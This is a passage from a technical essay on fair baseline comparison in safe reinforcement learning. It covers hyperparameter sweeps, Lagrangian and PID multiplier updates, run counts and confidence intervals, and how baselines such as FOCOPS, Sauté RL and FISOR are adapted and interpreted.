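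If the score is reward minus $w$ times cost, no value of $w$ selects the best safe setting, because on a plot of reward against cost that setting lies below the straight line between the other two. The clipping parameter of 0.1 scores highest for every $w$ below about 19.4, and the entropy coefficient of 0 scores highest for every $w$ above that. Penalising only the cost above 25 would select the best safe setting, once the weight exceeds 61.

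An author could therefore create a large gap between two identical algorithms by tuning the baseline for low cost and the new method for the highest reward among safe settings.

### Shared settings can favour one method

Using the same general settings for every method may favor some methods over others. Tomilin and colleagues took their settings from Brax, an earlier simulator with defaults tuned for unconstrained locomotion. On Point Push, lowering the clipping parameter from the default of 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of PPO-Lagrangian from 25.3 to 81.2, PPO-PID from 31.4 to 81.4 and P3O from 34.0 to 82.1. FOCOPS has no clipping parameter, and its reward in the same sweep never exceeded 53.5.

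The main *CRAX* results use 0.3, which is partly why FOCOPS wins Point Push at all or most levels of difficulty, if the Level 1 sweep is a guide. At 0.1, only PPO-Lagrangian would beat it under the benchmark's rule, with a cost of 24.9, because PPO-PID and P3O finished just over the limit, at 25.1 and 25.9. Changing one of FOCOPS's own settings raised its reward to 71.2 in runs of 500 million steps, but the other three reached higher rewards in 300 million.

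The entropy coefficient applies to all four methods, and it moves PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS in opposite directions on Point Push:

| Entropy coefficient | PPO-Lagrangian, reward | PPO-Lagrangian, cost | FOCOPS, reward | FOCOPS, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 24.6 | 53.5 | 26.4 |
| 0.005 (default) | 25.3 | 24.6 | 50.3 | 24.2 |
| 0.02 | 70.1 | 25.0 | 29.3 | 24.8 |

FOCOPS earns twice as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian at the default value, but less than half as much at 0.02. Using the same value for both methods favours one of them, so each method needs its own value.

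Cost is a poor indicator of whether a baseline is badly tuned. Across all the general settings in this sweep, PPO-Lagrangian's cost stayed between 24.6 and 25.1 while its reward ranged from 4.7 to 81.2. Tuning only the safety part of the algorithm would not have helped much, since changing the multiplier's step size from 3 to 10 or 30 gave rewards between 23.7 and 39.4.

### The multiplier and its update

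The performance of a baseline with a fixed cost penalty depends heavily on the size of the penalty. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) measured this in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, in which a point robot drives in a circle, reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box. For each task they trained PPO with 25 fixed values of the penalty multiplier $\lambda$, with ten runs of 10 million steps per value, and plotted reward and cost at the end of training against $\lambda$. The best fixed value is where the cost curve crosses the cost limit of 25.

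This value differed from task to task, and reward fell when $\lambda$ was larger. PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts $\lambda$ during training, matched the best fixed value on the circle and goal tasks and earned more reward on the other two, even though the fixed penalty had been tuned with 250 runs per task. In theory, training with the right fixed multiplier solves the same problem, so the extra reward suggests that the fixed-penalty agents had not reached their best policy. Spoor and colleagues attribute the difference to PPO-Lagrangian starting with almost no penalty, which lets the agent learn to earn reward first and correct its cost later. Neither method had fully converged on the box-pushing task.

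PPO-Lagrangian has a weakness of its own. Its multiplier keeps rising for as long as the cost exceeds the limit, so it tends to overshoot and then swing back. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, proposed the update that PPO-PID uses to damp these swings. Spoor and colleagues write it as

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\bigl(0,\;K_P\,e_k+K_I\,I_k+K_D\,\Delta_k\bigr),$$

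where $e_k$ is the current cost minus the limit, $I_k$ is the running total of that excess and $\Delta_k$ is the latest rise in cost. The ordinary update uses only the running total. Stooke and colleagues reported better performance and less sensitivity to settings.

Spoor and colleagues compared the two updates over six runs each. Time over the limit is the share of time steps in violation after the agent first reached the limit.

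| Task | Best reward, ordinary | Time over limit (%) | Best reward, PID | Time over limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99 | 44.7 | 47.82 | 17.3 |
| Goal | 18.76 | 47.3 | limit never reached | – |
| Button | 5.23 | 24.4 | 4.17 | 26.6 |
| Push | 3.04 | 20.8 | 3.63 | 2.2 |

The PID multiplier was steadier, but it clearly reduced violations on only two tasks. Spoor and colleagues conclude that PID control needs careful tuning. They tried one setting, with $K_P$ and $K_I$ at 0.0001 and $K_D$ at zero, while the ordinary update had a step size of 0.035. If the code follows the published formulas, an excess cost of 25 raises the ordinary multiplier by 0.875 per update and the PID running-total term by 0.0025. The PID agent may have failed on the goal task because its penalty grew too slowly.

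The "best reward" columns give the highest reward at any point in training where the cost was below the limit. This favours a method whose results fluctuate widely, because it has more lucky peaks. Saving the policy at that point and testing it on new episodes would remove the advantage.

Other studies disagree about how sensitive these methods are. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found that the multiplier's learning rate strongly affected the learning curves. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID control with several constraints at once and found that it followed the limits steadily only within a narrow range of settings. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) attributes swings and violations under both updates to sensitivity to settings. All three papers propose a competing method, so their authors had less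 reason to tune the baseline well.

By contrast, Tomilin and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian and PPO-PID ended close to the limit under most settings. Sootla and colleagues found no significant difference between PID control and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. A multiplier can swing throughout training and still produce an average final cost near 25, so the instability would show up in learning curves but not in final costs.

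### A sweep with a stated rule

Readers can check how tuning affected a comparison if a paper publishes both its sweep and its selection rule, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) does. The agent has to cross a simulated city to a fixed goal while avoiding pedestrians and, on the larger of two maps, a military zone. It has four options, one for driving to the next intersection in each direction. A shield makes the agent less likely to choose an option if a learned estimate gives that option a low chance of finishing safely.

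Two baselines use the same options without the shield. One subtracts a fixed penalty for each violation, and the other uses a Lagrangian multiplier. Ascari and colleagues tested six penalties between 0.1 and 1 and chose the one with the fewest violations. On the larger map, the agent had a return of zero with all six, so they were choosing among policies that never reached the goal. The selected penalty had 139.4 violations, and the runner-up had 139.9. The same learner reached the goal consistently with no penalty, so the useful range may lie between 0 and 0.1, which they did not test.

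For the Lagrangian baseline, Ascari and colleagues tried 16 combinations of cost limit and step size, with three runs each. Here they chose the fewest violations among the settings that solved the task. That condition makes a large difference on the larger map:

| Rule | Return | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest violations | 0.000 | 206 |
| Fewest violations among settings that solve the task | 0.602 | 773 |

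The condition excludes a baseline that is safe only because it fails the task, but it also favours the shield when the table counts violations. The shielded agent, which learned its safety estimates during training, had 83 per cent fewer violations than the Lagrangian baseline. If the baseline again had about 773, the shielded agent had about 130, which is only 36 per cent below 206. The shielded agent would have the fewest violations under either rule, and it also reached the goal.

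The condition is harsh with only three runs, because a single failure can be enough to reject a setting. One rejected setting had 481 violations and an average return of 0.402, which is about what two successful runs and one failure would give. More runs could show whether such a failure is typical of that setting.

Neither sweep varied PPO's own settings, which affected reward most in *CRAX*. Ascari and colleagues also used different network sizes and learning rates for the safety estimate on the two maps. They describe no sweep or selection rule for these values, so the amount of tuning behind the new method is unknown.

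### One algorithm in two programs

Copying a baseline's results from another paper saves computing time but adds differences between programs to the comparison. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian in both *CRAX* and Safety-Gymnasium on the same task, a four-legged robot under a speed limit. They matched the cost limit, episode length and reward scale, and ran each version ten times for 2 million steps.

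Both implementations of PPO-Lagrangian reached a reward of about 3,000 with a cost near 25, but the *CRAX* version levelled off after about 1 million steps and the other after about 1.9 million. If the test had stopped at 1 million steps, the *CRAX* version would have appeared better, even though both use the same algorithm. The two programs differ in how they simulate contact with the ground, in network size and in optimiser defaults. *CRAX* also squashes each action into the permitted range, while the other program samples actions without bounds and lets the simulator clip them. The large unbounded actions incurred a heavy effort penalty at the start, so the first rewards were about −175 in the other program and −10 in *CRAX*.

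Settings do not transfer directly between programs either. The multiplier's step size is 3 in *CRAX* and 0.035 in the experiments by Spoor and colleagues. *CRAX* updates the multiplier using the limit divided by the episode length, so the two step sizes are on different scales, and copying one into the other program would produce an unintended baseline.

### How many runs

Training runs with the same settings differ because the initial network weights and the exploration are random. Tomilin and colleagues trained all eight methods 20 times on each of the eight Level 1 tasks to see how many runs a comparison needs. They computed a 95 per cent confidence interval around the average final score and expressed half its width as a percentage of that average. Averaged over methods and tasks, this percentage fell from about 90 per cent with two runs to 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with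 five, and further runs reduced it by less.

The usual formula for this half-width explains the steep start:

$$\text{half-width}=t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

where $n$ is the number of runs, $s$ is their standard deviation and $t_{n-1}$ is a factor that is very large when $n$ is small. The half-width is about $9s$ for two runs, $2.5s$ for three, $1.2s$ for five and $0.7s$ for ten.

The formula depends on $s$, which a few runs can badly underestimate. On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20, because the first three happened to give similar results. Such an underestimate is likely when runs occasionally fail. If one run in five fails to learn the task, three runs will all succeed 51 per cent of the time, and the resulting interval will not reflect the failures. Ten runs will all succeed only 11 per cent of the time.

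The number of runs needed depends on the task. With ten runs, the half-width was about 5 per cent on Point Goal and Point Circle but about 30 per cent on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. In the main results for Point Push at Level 1, FOCOPS earned a reward of 64.3, P3O 47.7 and PPO-Lagrangian 26.6. If the half-width is 30 per cent for each method, chance could easily explain FOCOPS's lead over P3O, but not so easily its lead over PPO-Lagrangian.

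The tuning sweeps in *CRAX* used only three runs per setting, so the smaller differences between settings are weak evidence. On Reacher Reach, P3O earned a reward of 31.4 over three runs in a sweep and 98.6 over ten runs in the main results, with the same settings and training length. The other four methods in that sweep also earned more in the main results, so some unreported difference between the experiments may have contributed. On Point Push, the jump in reward from 25 to 81 with a different clipping value is more convincing, because it appeared in three related methods and an intermediate clipping value gave all three intermediate rewards.

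Estimating how often training produces an unsafe policy takes more runs than measuring reward. Even if ten out of ten runs are safe, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 26 per cent.

### What equal tuning can mean

The simplest standard is to try the same number of settings for every method. This guards against a bias that comes from picking the best of several noisy results. Suppose every setting of a method has a true average reward of 50, and the measured averages have a standard error of 10. The highest measured average will typically be about 58 with three settings and about 66 with twelve. Retraining the selected setting with new random seeds removes this bias.

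Giving every method the same number of tuning trials still favours methods with few settings. Trying three values of PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier step size takes three trials, while trying every combination of three values for each of PPO-PID's three gains takes 27. The number of trials also leaves out the informal tuning a new method receives during development.

Giving each method equal computing time suits a researcher whose main limit is hardware, but it penalises slow methods. In *CRAX*, a run of 500 million steps on Reacher Reach took 13 minutes with PPO and 41 with SAC, so the time needed for twelve PPO trials allows fewer than four SAC trials. This ratio depends on the program and the hardware. For a robot that learns in the real world, an equal number of environment steps would be a better standard, since each step takes time and risks damage.

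An author can also use the settings that a baseline's developers recommend. This protects against careless choices, and reproducing a published result with those settings is a good way to check the code. But the developers chose them for their own tasks. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), which introduced FOCOPS, reports that a coefficient of 1.5 on policy change worked best for robots with a speed limit, and that other values did 7.4 per cent worse on average. Tomilin and colleagues adopted 1.5, but on Point Push, a coefficient of 0.5 raised FOCOPS's reward from 52.8 to 71.2 and lowered its cost from 25.4 to 24.0, which turned an unsafe result into a safe one.

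## Which baselines to include, and what each can show

Careful tuning and enough runs make each method's score more reliable, but the meaning of a gap between two scores also depends on why the baseline was included. A baseline can be a competitor built for the same problem, a method adapted to it, a reference point or an ablation, and each supports a different claim.

### Four roles in one experiment

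*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* contains an example of each role. Its new method, USL, trains a policy with a fixed penalty on predicted future cost above a limit. It then adjusts each proposed action in up to 20 small steps to bring the predicted cost down. In one task, a four-legged robot incurs a cost of 1 on every step on which it runs faster than 1.5 metres per second. These are averages over five training runs:

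| Method | Role | Reward | Unsafe steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible Actor-Critic | Competitor | 979 | 1.1 |
| Safety Layer | Adapted method | 936 | 12.7 |
| TD3, no constraint | Reference point | 1,382 | 95.3 |
| USL without the adjustment of actions | Ablation | 1,016 | 5.1 |
| USL | New method | 966 | 0.6 |

Feasible Actor-Critic also limits the predicted future cost in every state and runs on the same learner, TD3, so a comparison with it can support the claim that USL is the better algorithm. On this task the evidence is weak, because the confidence intervals for unsafe steps overlap and Feasible Actor-Critic got slightly more reward. The gap is clear on the task where a drone follows a path. There, 0.2 per cent of steps were unsafe with USL, compared with 6.3 per cent with Feasible Actor-Critic.

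Safety Layer uses a linear model to predict the cost of the next step and adjusts each action so that the predicted cost is acceptable. The study rebuilt it on TD3 and gave it the same 0-or-1 cost as every other method. This cost jumps at the speed limit, and a linear model fits that jump badly. The 12.7 per cent is therefore a result for this version of Safety Layer, and is weak evidence of how the method would do with a cost that rises gradually as the robot speeds up.

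TD3 shows that the limit binds and roughly how much the constraint reduces reward. It can't show that USL handles constraints well, since almost any method that reacts to cost would look safe next to TD3's 95 per cent. The study also uses TD3's reward as an upper bound, but TD3 earned 0.16 and USL 0.96 on a task where a robot arm pushes a cube.

In the ablation, removing the adjustment of actions raised unsafe steps from 0.6 to 5.1 per cent, and removing the penalty instead raised them to 38.9 per cent, so both parts matter on this task. On the drone task, either part alone kept unsafe steps below 1 per cent. Ablations can show where a gain comes from, but a method whose parts all help may still be worse than its competitors.

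### Assigning a published method to a role

The following steps sort a published method into one of the first three roles. An ablation doesn't need sorting because it is built from the new method.

1. Write the method's constraint as an inequality, with its cost function, discounting, episode length and cost limit.
2. List the environments in which the inequality has to hold.
3. List what the method knows before training and what it can use while it acts.
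4. Note whether it has to be safe during training or only afterwards.
5. Compare the answers with those for the new method. If all four match, the published method is a competitor. If a change to its settings or code removes the differences, it can be an adapted method. Otherwise it is a reference point.

The inequality matters because labels vary between papers. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists both Sauté RL and CPO as "soft"-constraint methods and reserves "hard" for a requirement of zero violations. Yet Sauté RL limits the cost of every episode, while CPO limits only the average.

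Suppose a paper's target is an expected undiscounted cost of at most 25 per 1,000-step episode. Training and testing use the same simulator, the learner starts without a model of it, and only the final policy has to be safe.

| Method | Difference from the target | Role | Change that brings it closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | Also aims to meet the limit at every update | Competitor | None |
| Sauté RL | Limits the cost of every episode | Adapted method | Raise its limit until its mean cost is 25 |
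| CVaR method | Limits the mean cost of the worst episodes | Adapted method | Set the tail fraction to 1 |
| Robust method | Limits cost in the worst of several environments | Adapted method | Reduce the uncertainty set to the one simulator |
| Shield with a supplied model | Limits the chance of any violation, also in training | Reference point | Put the same shield around every learner |

CPO is a competitor even though it also tries to satisfy the constraint during training, which may explain a slow start. The changes to the CVaR and robust methods make their constraints exactly match the target constraint, but also remove what distinguishes each method, so the results are evidence about the remaining optimiser. The same table can include the unmodified versions as reference points, to show how much reward is lost under their stricter constraints.

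No setting makes Sauté RL constrain the average cost instead of the cost of each episode. Raising its limit lets its average cost reach the full amount the test permits, but the method still can't offset a very high-cost episode with several zero-cost ones.

The shield's role depends on how much information it has. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a shield with a backup policy that takes over when a proposed action is too risky. In one mode, the shield has the exact transition probabilities and guarantees safety from the start of training. In another, it estimates the probabilities from data, and in a third, it learns the risk of each action directly, without a model. Only the first mode needs information that the target's learner does not start with, so an author could adapt the third.

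The constraint would still differ. The shield keeps the chance that an episode ever becomes unsafe at or below some $\varepsilon$, which caps the expected number of unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode at $1{,}000\,\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.025$, every policy that satisfies the shield's constraint also meets the target of 25. But a robot that spends 20 steps of every episode in a hazard meets the target and still violates the shield's constraint, because all of its episodes become unsafe.

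### What each adaptation distorts

Lowering the cost limit can make an average-cost baseline overcautious, as with the Boole and Markov conversions, so its reward understates what the algorithm could achieve under the real constraint. The lower limit may also fail to produce the intended safety if the algorithm doesn't follow it closely.

A changed cost signal can match the new constraint exactly, as the single cost for a failure does, but it may be sparse or lose information about how close the agent is to danger. Zheng and colleagues had to make such a change for their own method, FISOR, because it needs a measure of how far each state is from a violation and the benchmark provides only a cost. They used −1 for every safe state and 25 for every unsafe one, so a robot one centimetre from a hazard gets the same value as one on the far side of the room.

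Adding the remaining allowance to the state gives the learner more to learn, since the same position can now require different actions depending on how much allowance is left. If the baseline receives no extra training, this added difficulty may account for part of its lower reward.

A baseline trained on varied environments still meets its limit only on average across them, unless you also change its constraint. It trains for fewer steps in each environment, so it may earn less reward in the nominal one.

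An author can check for these distortions by running the original code on a task from its paper, then running both the original and adapted versions on the new task. If the original reproduces its published result and the adapted version does worse than the original on the new task, the adaptation is a likely cause.

### How EigenSafe changed its baselines

Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, compared their method with two constrained methods from slightly different settings, RESPO and EFPPO, and with unconstrained SAC. EigenSafe concerns failures that end the run, such as a robot dropping a ball. If failure remains possible, the chance of having avoided it for $t$ steps eventually shrinks like

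$$\Pr[\text{still safe after } t \text{ steps}]\approx k\,\rho^{t},$$

where $\rho$ is the same for every starting state and $k$ depends on the state. A $\rho$ of 0.999 reduces the chance by a third over 400 steps. EigenSafe learns $\rho$ and a safety score for each action, and constrains the policy to keep $\rho$ above a chosen value.

Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the baselines were not designed for exactly this setting. They changed the algorithms only where necessary and used the same hyperparameters for all baselines. The constraints were more alike than the different theories suggest, because the experiments set the target for $\rho$ to 1, which means no loss of safety over time. EFPPO likewise requires the robot to remain safe at every step.

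EFPPO needed a change to its objective. It minimises a cost that can't be negative, whereas the tasks supply a reward to maximise. (This cost measures task performance, separately from safety.) Jang and colleagues scaled and shifted the reward so that minimising the new cost would maximise the reward. In the simplest version, each step costs $b-r_t$, where $b$ is at least as large as the highest reward. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted total is

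$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t(b-r_t)=b\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}-\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t .$$

If every episode has the same length, the first term is constant and doesn't change the best policy. If episodes can end early, the first term grows with $T$, which favours short episodes. With $b=1$, $\gamma=0.99$ and a reward of 0.5 per step, a 20-step episode has a cost of 9.1 and a 200-step episode has a cost of 43.3, although the longer one earns more reward. EFPPO's published objective avoids this problem by using an infinite horizon, but only if the code keeps adding cost after a run ends, which anyone borrowing this adaptation should check.

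Identical hyperparameters can still favour one method, as they did in *CRAX*. The methods may also use different learning algorithms. For example, EigenSafe builds on SAC, while EFPPO, judging by its name, builds on PPO.

Jang and colleagues ran each method for 60 test episodes on each of four simulated tasks. They plot reward against the number of steps before a failure or the end of the episode, and EigenSafe has the best balance of the two on all four tasks. They attribute this to a more accurate assessment of safety. Testing that explanation would require an ablation that keeps EigenSafe's learner and replaces only its safety score with a reachability estimate like RESPO's.

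The choice of safety measure can also change which policy looks safer. Suppose one policy fails at step 10 in half its episodes and completes all 400 steps in the rest, while another always fails at step 300. The second averages more steps, 300 against 205, but never finishes an episode safely. Also reporting the share of episodes with a failure would show this.

### FISOR under an average-cost test

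FISOR is an offline method, so it learns from recorded data without acting in the environment. Its constraint allows no violations at any step. From the data, it estimates the worst violation that would occur from each state onward if the agent behaved as safely as possible. When a violation is avoidable, FISOR favours high-reward actions among those it estimates to be safe. If a violation is unavoidable, it minimises the violation.

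Zheng and colleagues compared FISOR with six offline baselines on 26 tasks. Behaviour cloning (BC) only imitates the recorded data. The other five limit expected cost in different ways. For example, BCQ-Lag uses a Lagrange multiplier, and CPQ treats actions missing from the data as unsafe. They scored every method by its average episode cost, with strict limits of 10 on the nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 5 on the rest to imitate safety-critical applications. They apparently trained the constrained baselines at these limits too. The table counts tasks in their published results, which average 20 test episodes for each of three training runs.

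| Method | Tasks within the limit | Tasks with a cost of 0.00 | Tasks with the best reward within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 26 | 7 | 20 |
| CPQ | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| CDT | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| TREBI | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| COptiDICE | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BC | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The form of this test does not favour FISOR. The five constrained baselines are designed to meet a limit on average cost, which is looser than zero violations. If they trained at the same limits, they failed at the kind of problem they were designed for, and the difference between soft and hard constraints can't explain their failure. FISOR failed to meet its own stricter constraint on 19 of the 26 tasks, with an average cost of 8.9 on one of them. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that zero violations are still not achievable in some cases.

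The low cost limit does favour FISOR, which aims for zero cost. If the limit were raised to 25 and the policies stayed the same, TREBI would pass seven of the nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks instead of three. FISOR would still pass all nine, and it earned more reward than TREBI on five of those seven, so its lead would shrink but probably not disappear.

Zheng and colleagues also tested the softer methods at three cost limits on three tasks. Most were highly sensitive to the limit, and a lower limit sometimes led to a higher final cost. This is evidence that tightening the limit doesn't always fix these baselines, though it covers only a few of the tasks.

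The reward column also needs careful interpretation. FISOR was the only method within the limit on seven of its 20 wins, and on eight more the only other safe method was CPQ, which earned almost no reward. Some methods with softer constraints earned more than FISOR without incurring more cost. On a drone task, CDT earned 0.58 with a cost of 1.5, while FISOR earned 0.30 with a cost of 2.8. On a car task, COptiDICE earned more than FISOR with no recorded cost.

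For comparison, Zheng and colleagues also adapted two online methods, Sauté RL and RCRL, to recorded data by combining each with an offline learner that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. RCRL has a hard constraint like FISOR's. After careful tuning, the Sauté RL version met the limit on three tasks. The RCRL version met it on 13, but earned almost no reward on any of them.

These failures are weak evidence about Sauté RL and RCRL themselves. Staying close to the recorded actions may conflict with Sauté RL's central idea, because whoever made the recordings presumably ignored the remaining allowance. FISOR's policy is also a diffusion model, which can represent several distinct actions for one state. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a conventional policy, FISOR met the limit on only one of six car tasks.

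That ablation allows a closer comparison with RCRL, since neither version has a diffusion policy. FISOR had the lower cost on five of the six tasks, which suggests that its learning rule also helps, although the two versions still differ in other ways.

### Running every method on every test

A study can separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the constraint formulation if it runs every method on every test, including the test for the method's own constraint. A baseline that fails the test for its own constraint has a problem with its code, tuning or training, and its results on the other tests are hard to interpret. If the evaluation records the cost at every step, the same episodes give the average cost, the tail of the cost distribution and the share of episodes with a violation. Only tests in changed environments need new episodes.

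The study also has to train each method at several cost limits. Otherwise one method may earn more reward only because it takes more risk. Here is an invented example:

| Method and cost limit | Reward | Mean cost | Episodes over 25 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-cost method, limit 25 | 100 | 25 | 30 |
| Average-cost method, limit 10 | 75 | 10 | 5 |
| Every-episode method, limit 25 | 80 | 20 | 5 |
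| Every-episode method, limit 32 | 90 | 25 | 60 |

If both methods run only at a limit of 25, one earns more reward and the other is safer, so the comparison doesn't show which is better. Running them at other limits too lets us compare their rewards at equal measured safety. At a mean cost of 25, the average-cost method earns 10 more reward. When 5 per cent of episodes exceed 25, the every-episode method earns 5 more. Each method earns more under the safety measure that matches its own constraint, as we would expect if the difference came from their formulations. If one method had earned more in both comparisons, its algorithm or tuning would be the more likely reason.

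Two methods will rarely have exactly the same measured safety, so the author has to estimate rewards between the tested limits. Drawing a straight line between two results is reasonable for mean cost and for the share of bad episodes, because an agent could reach any point on the line by choosing randomly between the two policies before each episode. This doesn't work for CVaR. If one policy always has a cost of 0 and another always has a cost of 100, an even mixture has a cost of 100 in half of its episodes. The worst 10 per cent therefore average 100, while the straight line would give 50. For tail cost, the author should train at more limits instead of interpolating.

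When each method trains only under its own constraint, a comparison at equal safety still mixes the effect of the learner with that of the constraint. A stronger design trains each learner under each constraint. For example, PPO can be trained once with a Lagrange multiplier, which limits average cost, and once inside the Sauté RL wrapper, which limits the cost of every episode. The gap between those two runs measures the effect of the constraint and how it is enforced. To measure the effect of the learner, we can compare two learners under the same constraint.

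Sweeping the limit takes more computing time. Five methods at five limits with ten runs each require 250 training runs per task, or about 54 hours at the 13 minutes that Tomilin and colleagues measured for a PPO run on Reacher Reach. On slower simulators, an author could sweep the limit on two or three tasks, as Zheng and colleagues did, and make the stronger claim only for those tasks.

### Should a paper leave out methods from other settings?

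*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* aims for a safe final policy without prior knowledge, so it reasonably excludes methods that prevent all violations during training, which rely on known dynamics or a carefully designed energy function. But the study also reports the share of unsafe steps over all of training, and USL's share was the lowest or tied for lowest on all six tasks. That result compares USL only with methods that have similar knowledge, so it can't show that USL is a good choice for someone who needs safe training and has a model of the robot.

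A strict rule against baselines from other settings would also have hidden useful results. Zheng and colleagues classify FISOR as the only offline method with a hard constraint, so the rule would have left them with no published competitor. Readers would not have learned that a method built for zero violations can keep average cost down more reliably than methods built to do so, or that COptiDICE did better than FISOR on the car task, even by FISOR's own standard. Someone with a robot and a set of recordings has to choose among all these methods, whatever constraints their developers had in mind.

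The case for excluding baselines with a different objective is that a test can reward a method for its objective rather than its quality. If the table ranks methods by the share of episodes with cost over 25, a mediocre optimiser for that share may beat an excellent optimiser for average cost. The author can then present the effect of choosing that test as an advance in algorithms. Adding more baselines that optimise average cost makes the new method look stronger without improving the evidence.

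An application can supply the measure for comparing methods. Suppose a warehouse operator allows at most one collision per 1,000 deliveries and wants as many deliveries per hour as possible. A method that optimises this directly has a real advantage for the operator, and it is fair to count that advantage. Every other method should then be allowed to use whichever internal cost limit gives the best result on the operator's measure, and the final scores should come from new test episodes.

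This reply is convincing if someone fixes the measure, the limit and the tasks before seeing any results. This prevents an author from picking a favourable test afterwards, but the author may still have designed the method and the test together. A requirement from a customer, regulator or earlier benchmark is therefore better evidence than one from the paper's own authors. Zheng and colleagues' limits of 10 and 5 imitate an application's strictness but don't come from a particular one, so the results at other limits matter.

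The better policy is to include strong methods from other settings and label their roles, because leaving them out removes information that readers can't recover. The claim then has to match the roles. For FISOR's main result, an accurate statement would be:

We compared FISOR with six baselines on 26 offline tasks. FISOR, which we trained to avoid every violation, kept its average cost within our limits (10 in Safety-Gymnasium and 5 elsewhere) on all 26 tasks, while the best baseline did so on 13. The methods differ in constraint, learning rule and policy network, so we can't tell from this result which difference is responsible for the gap.
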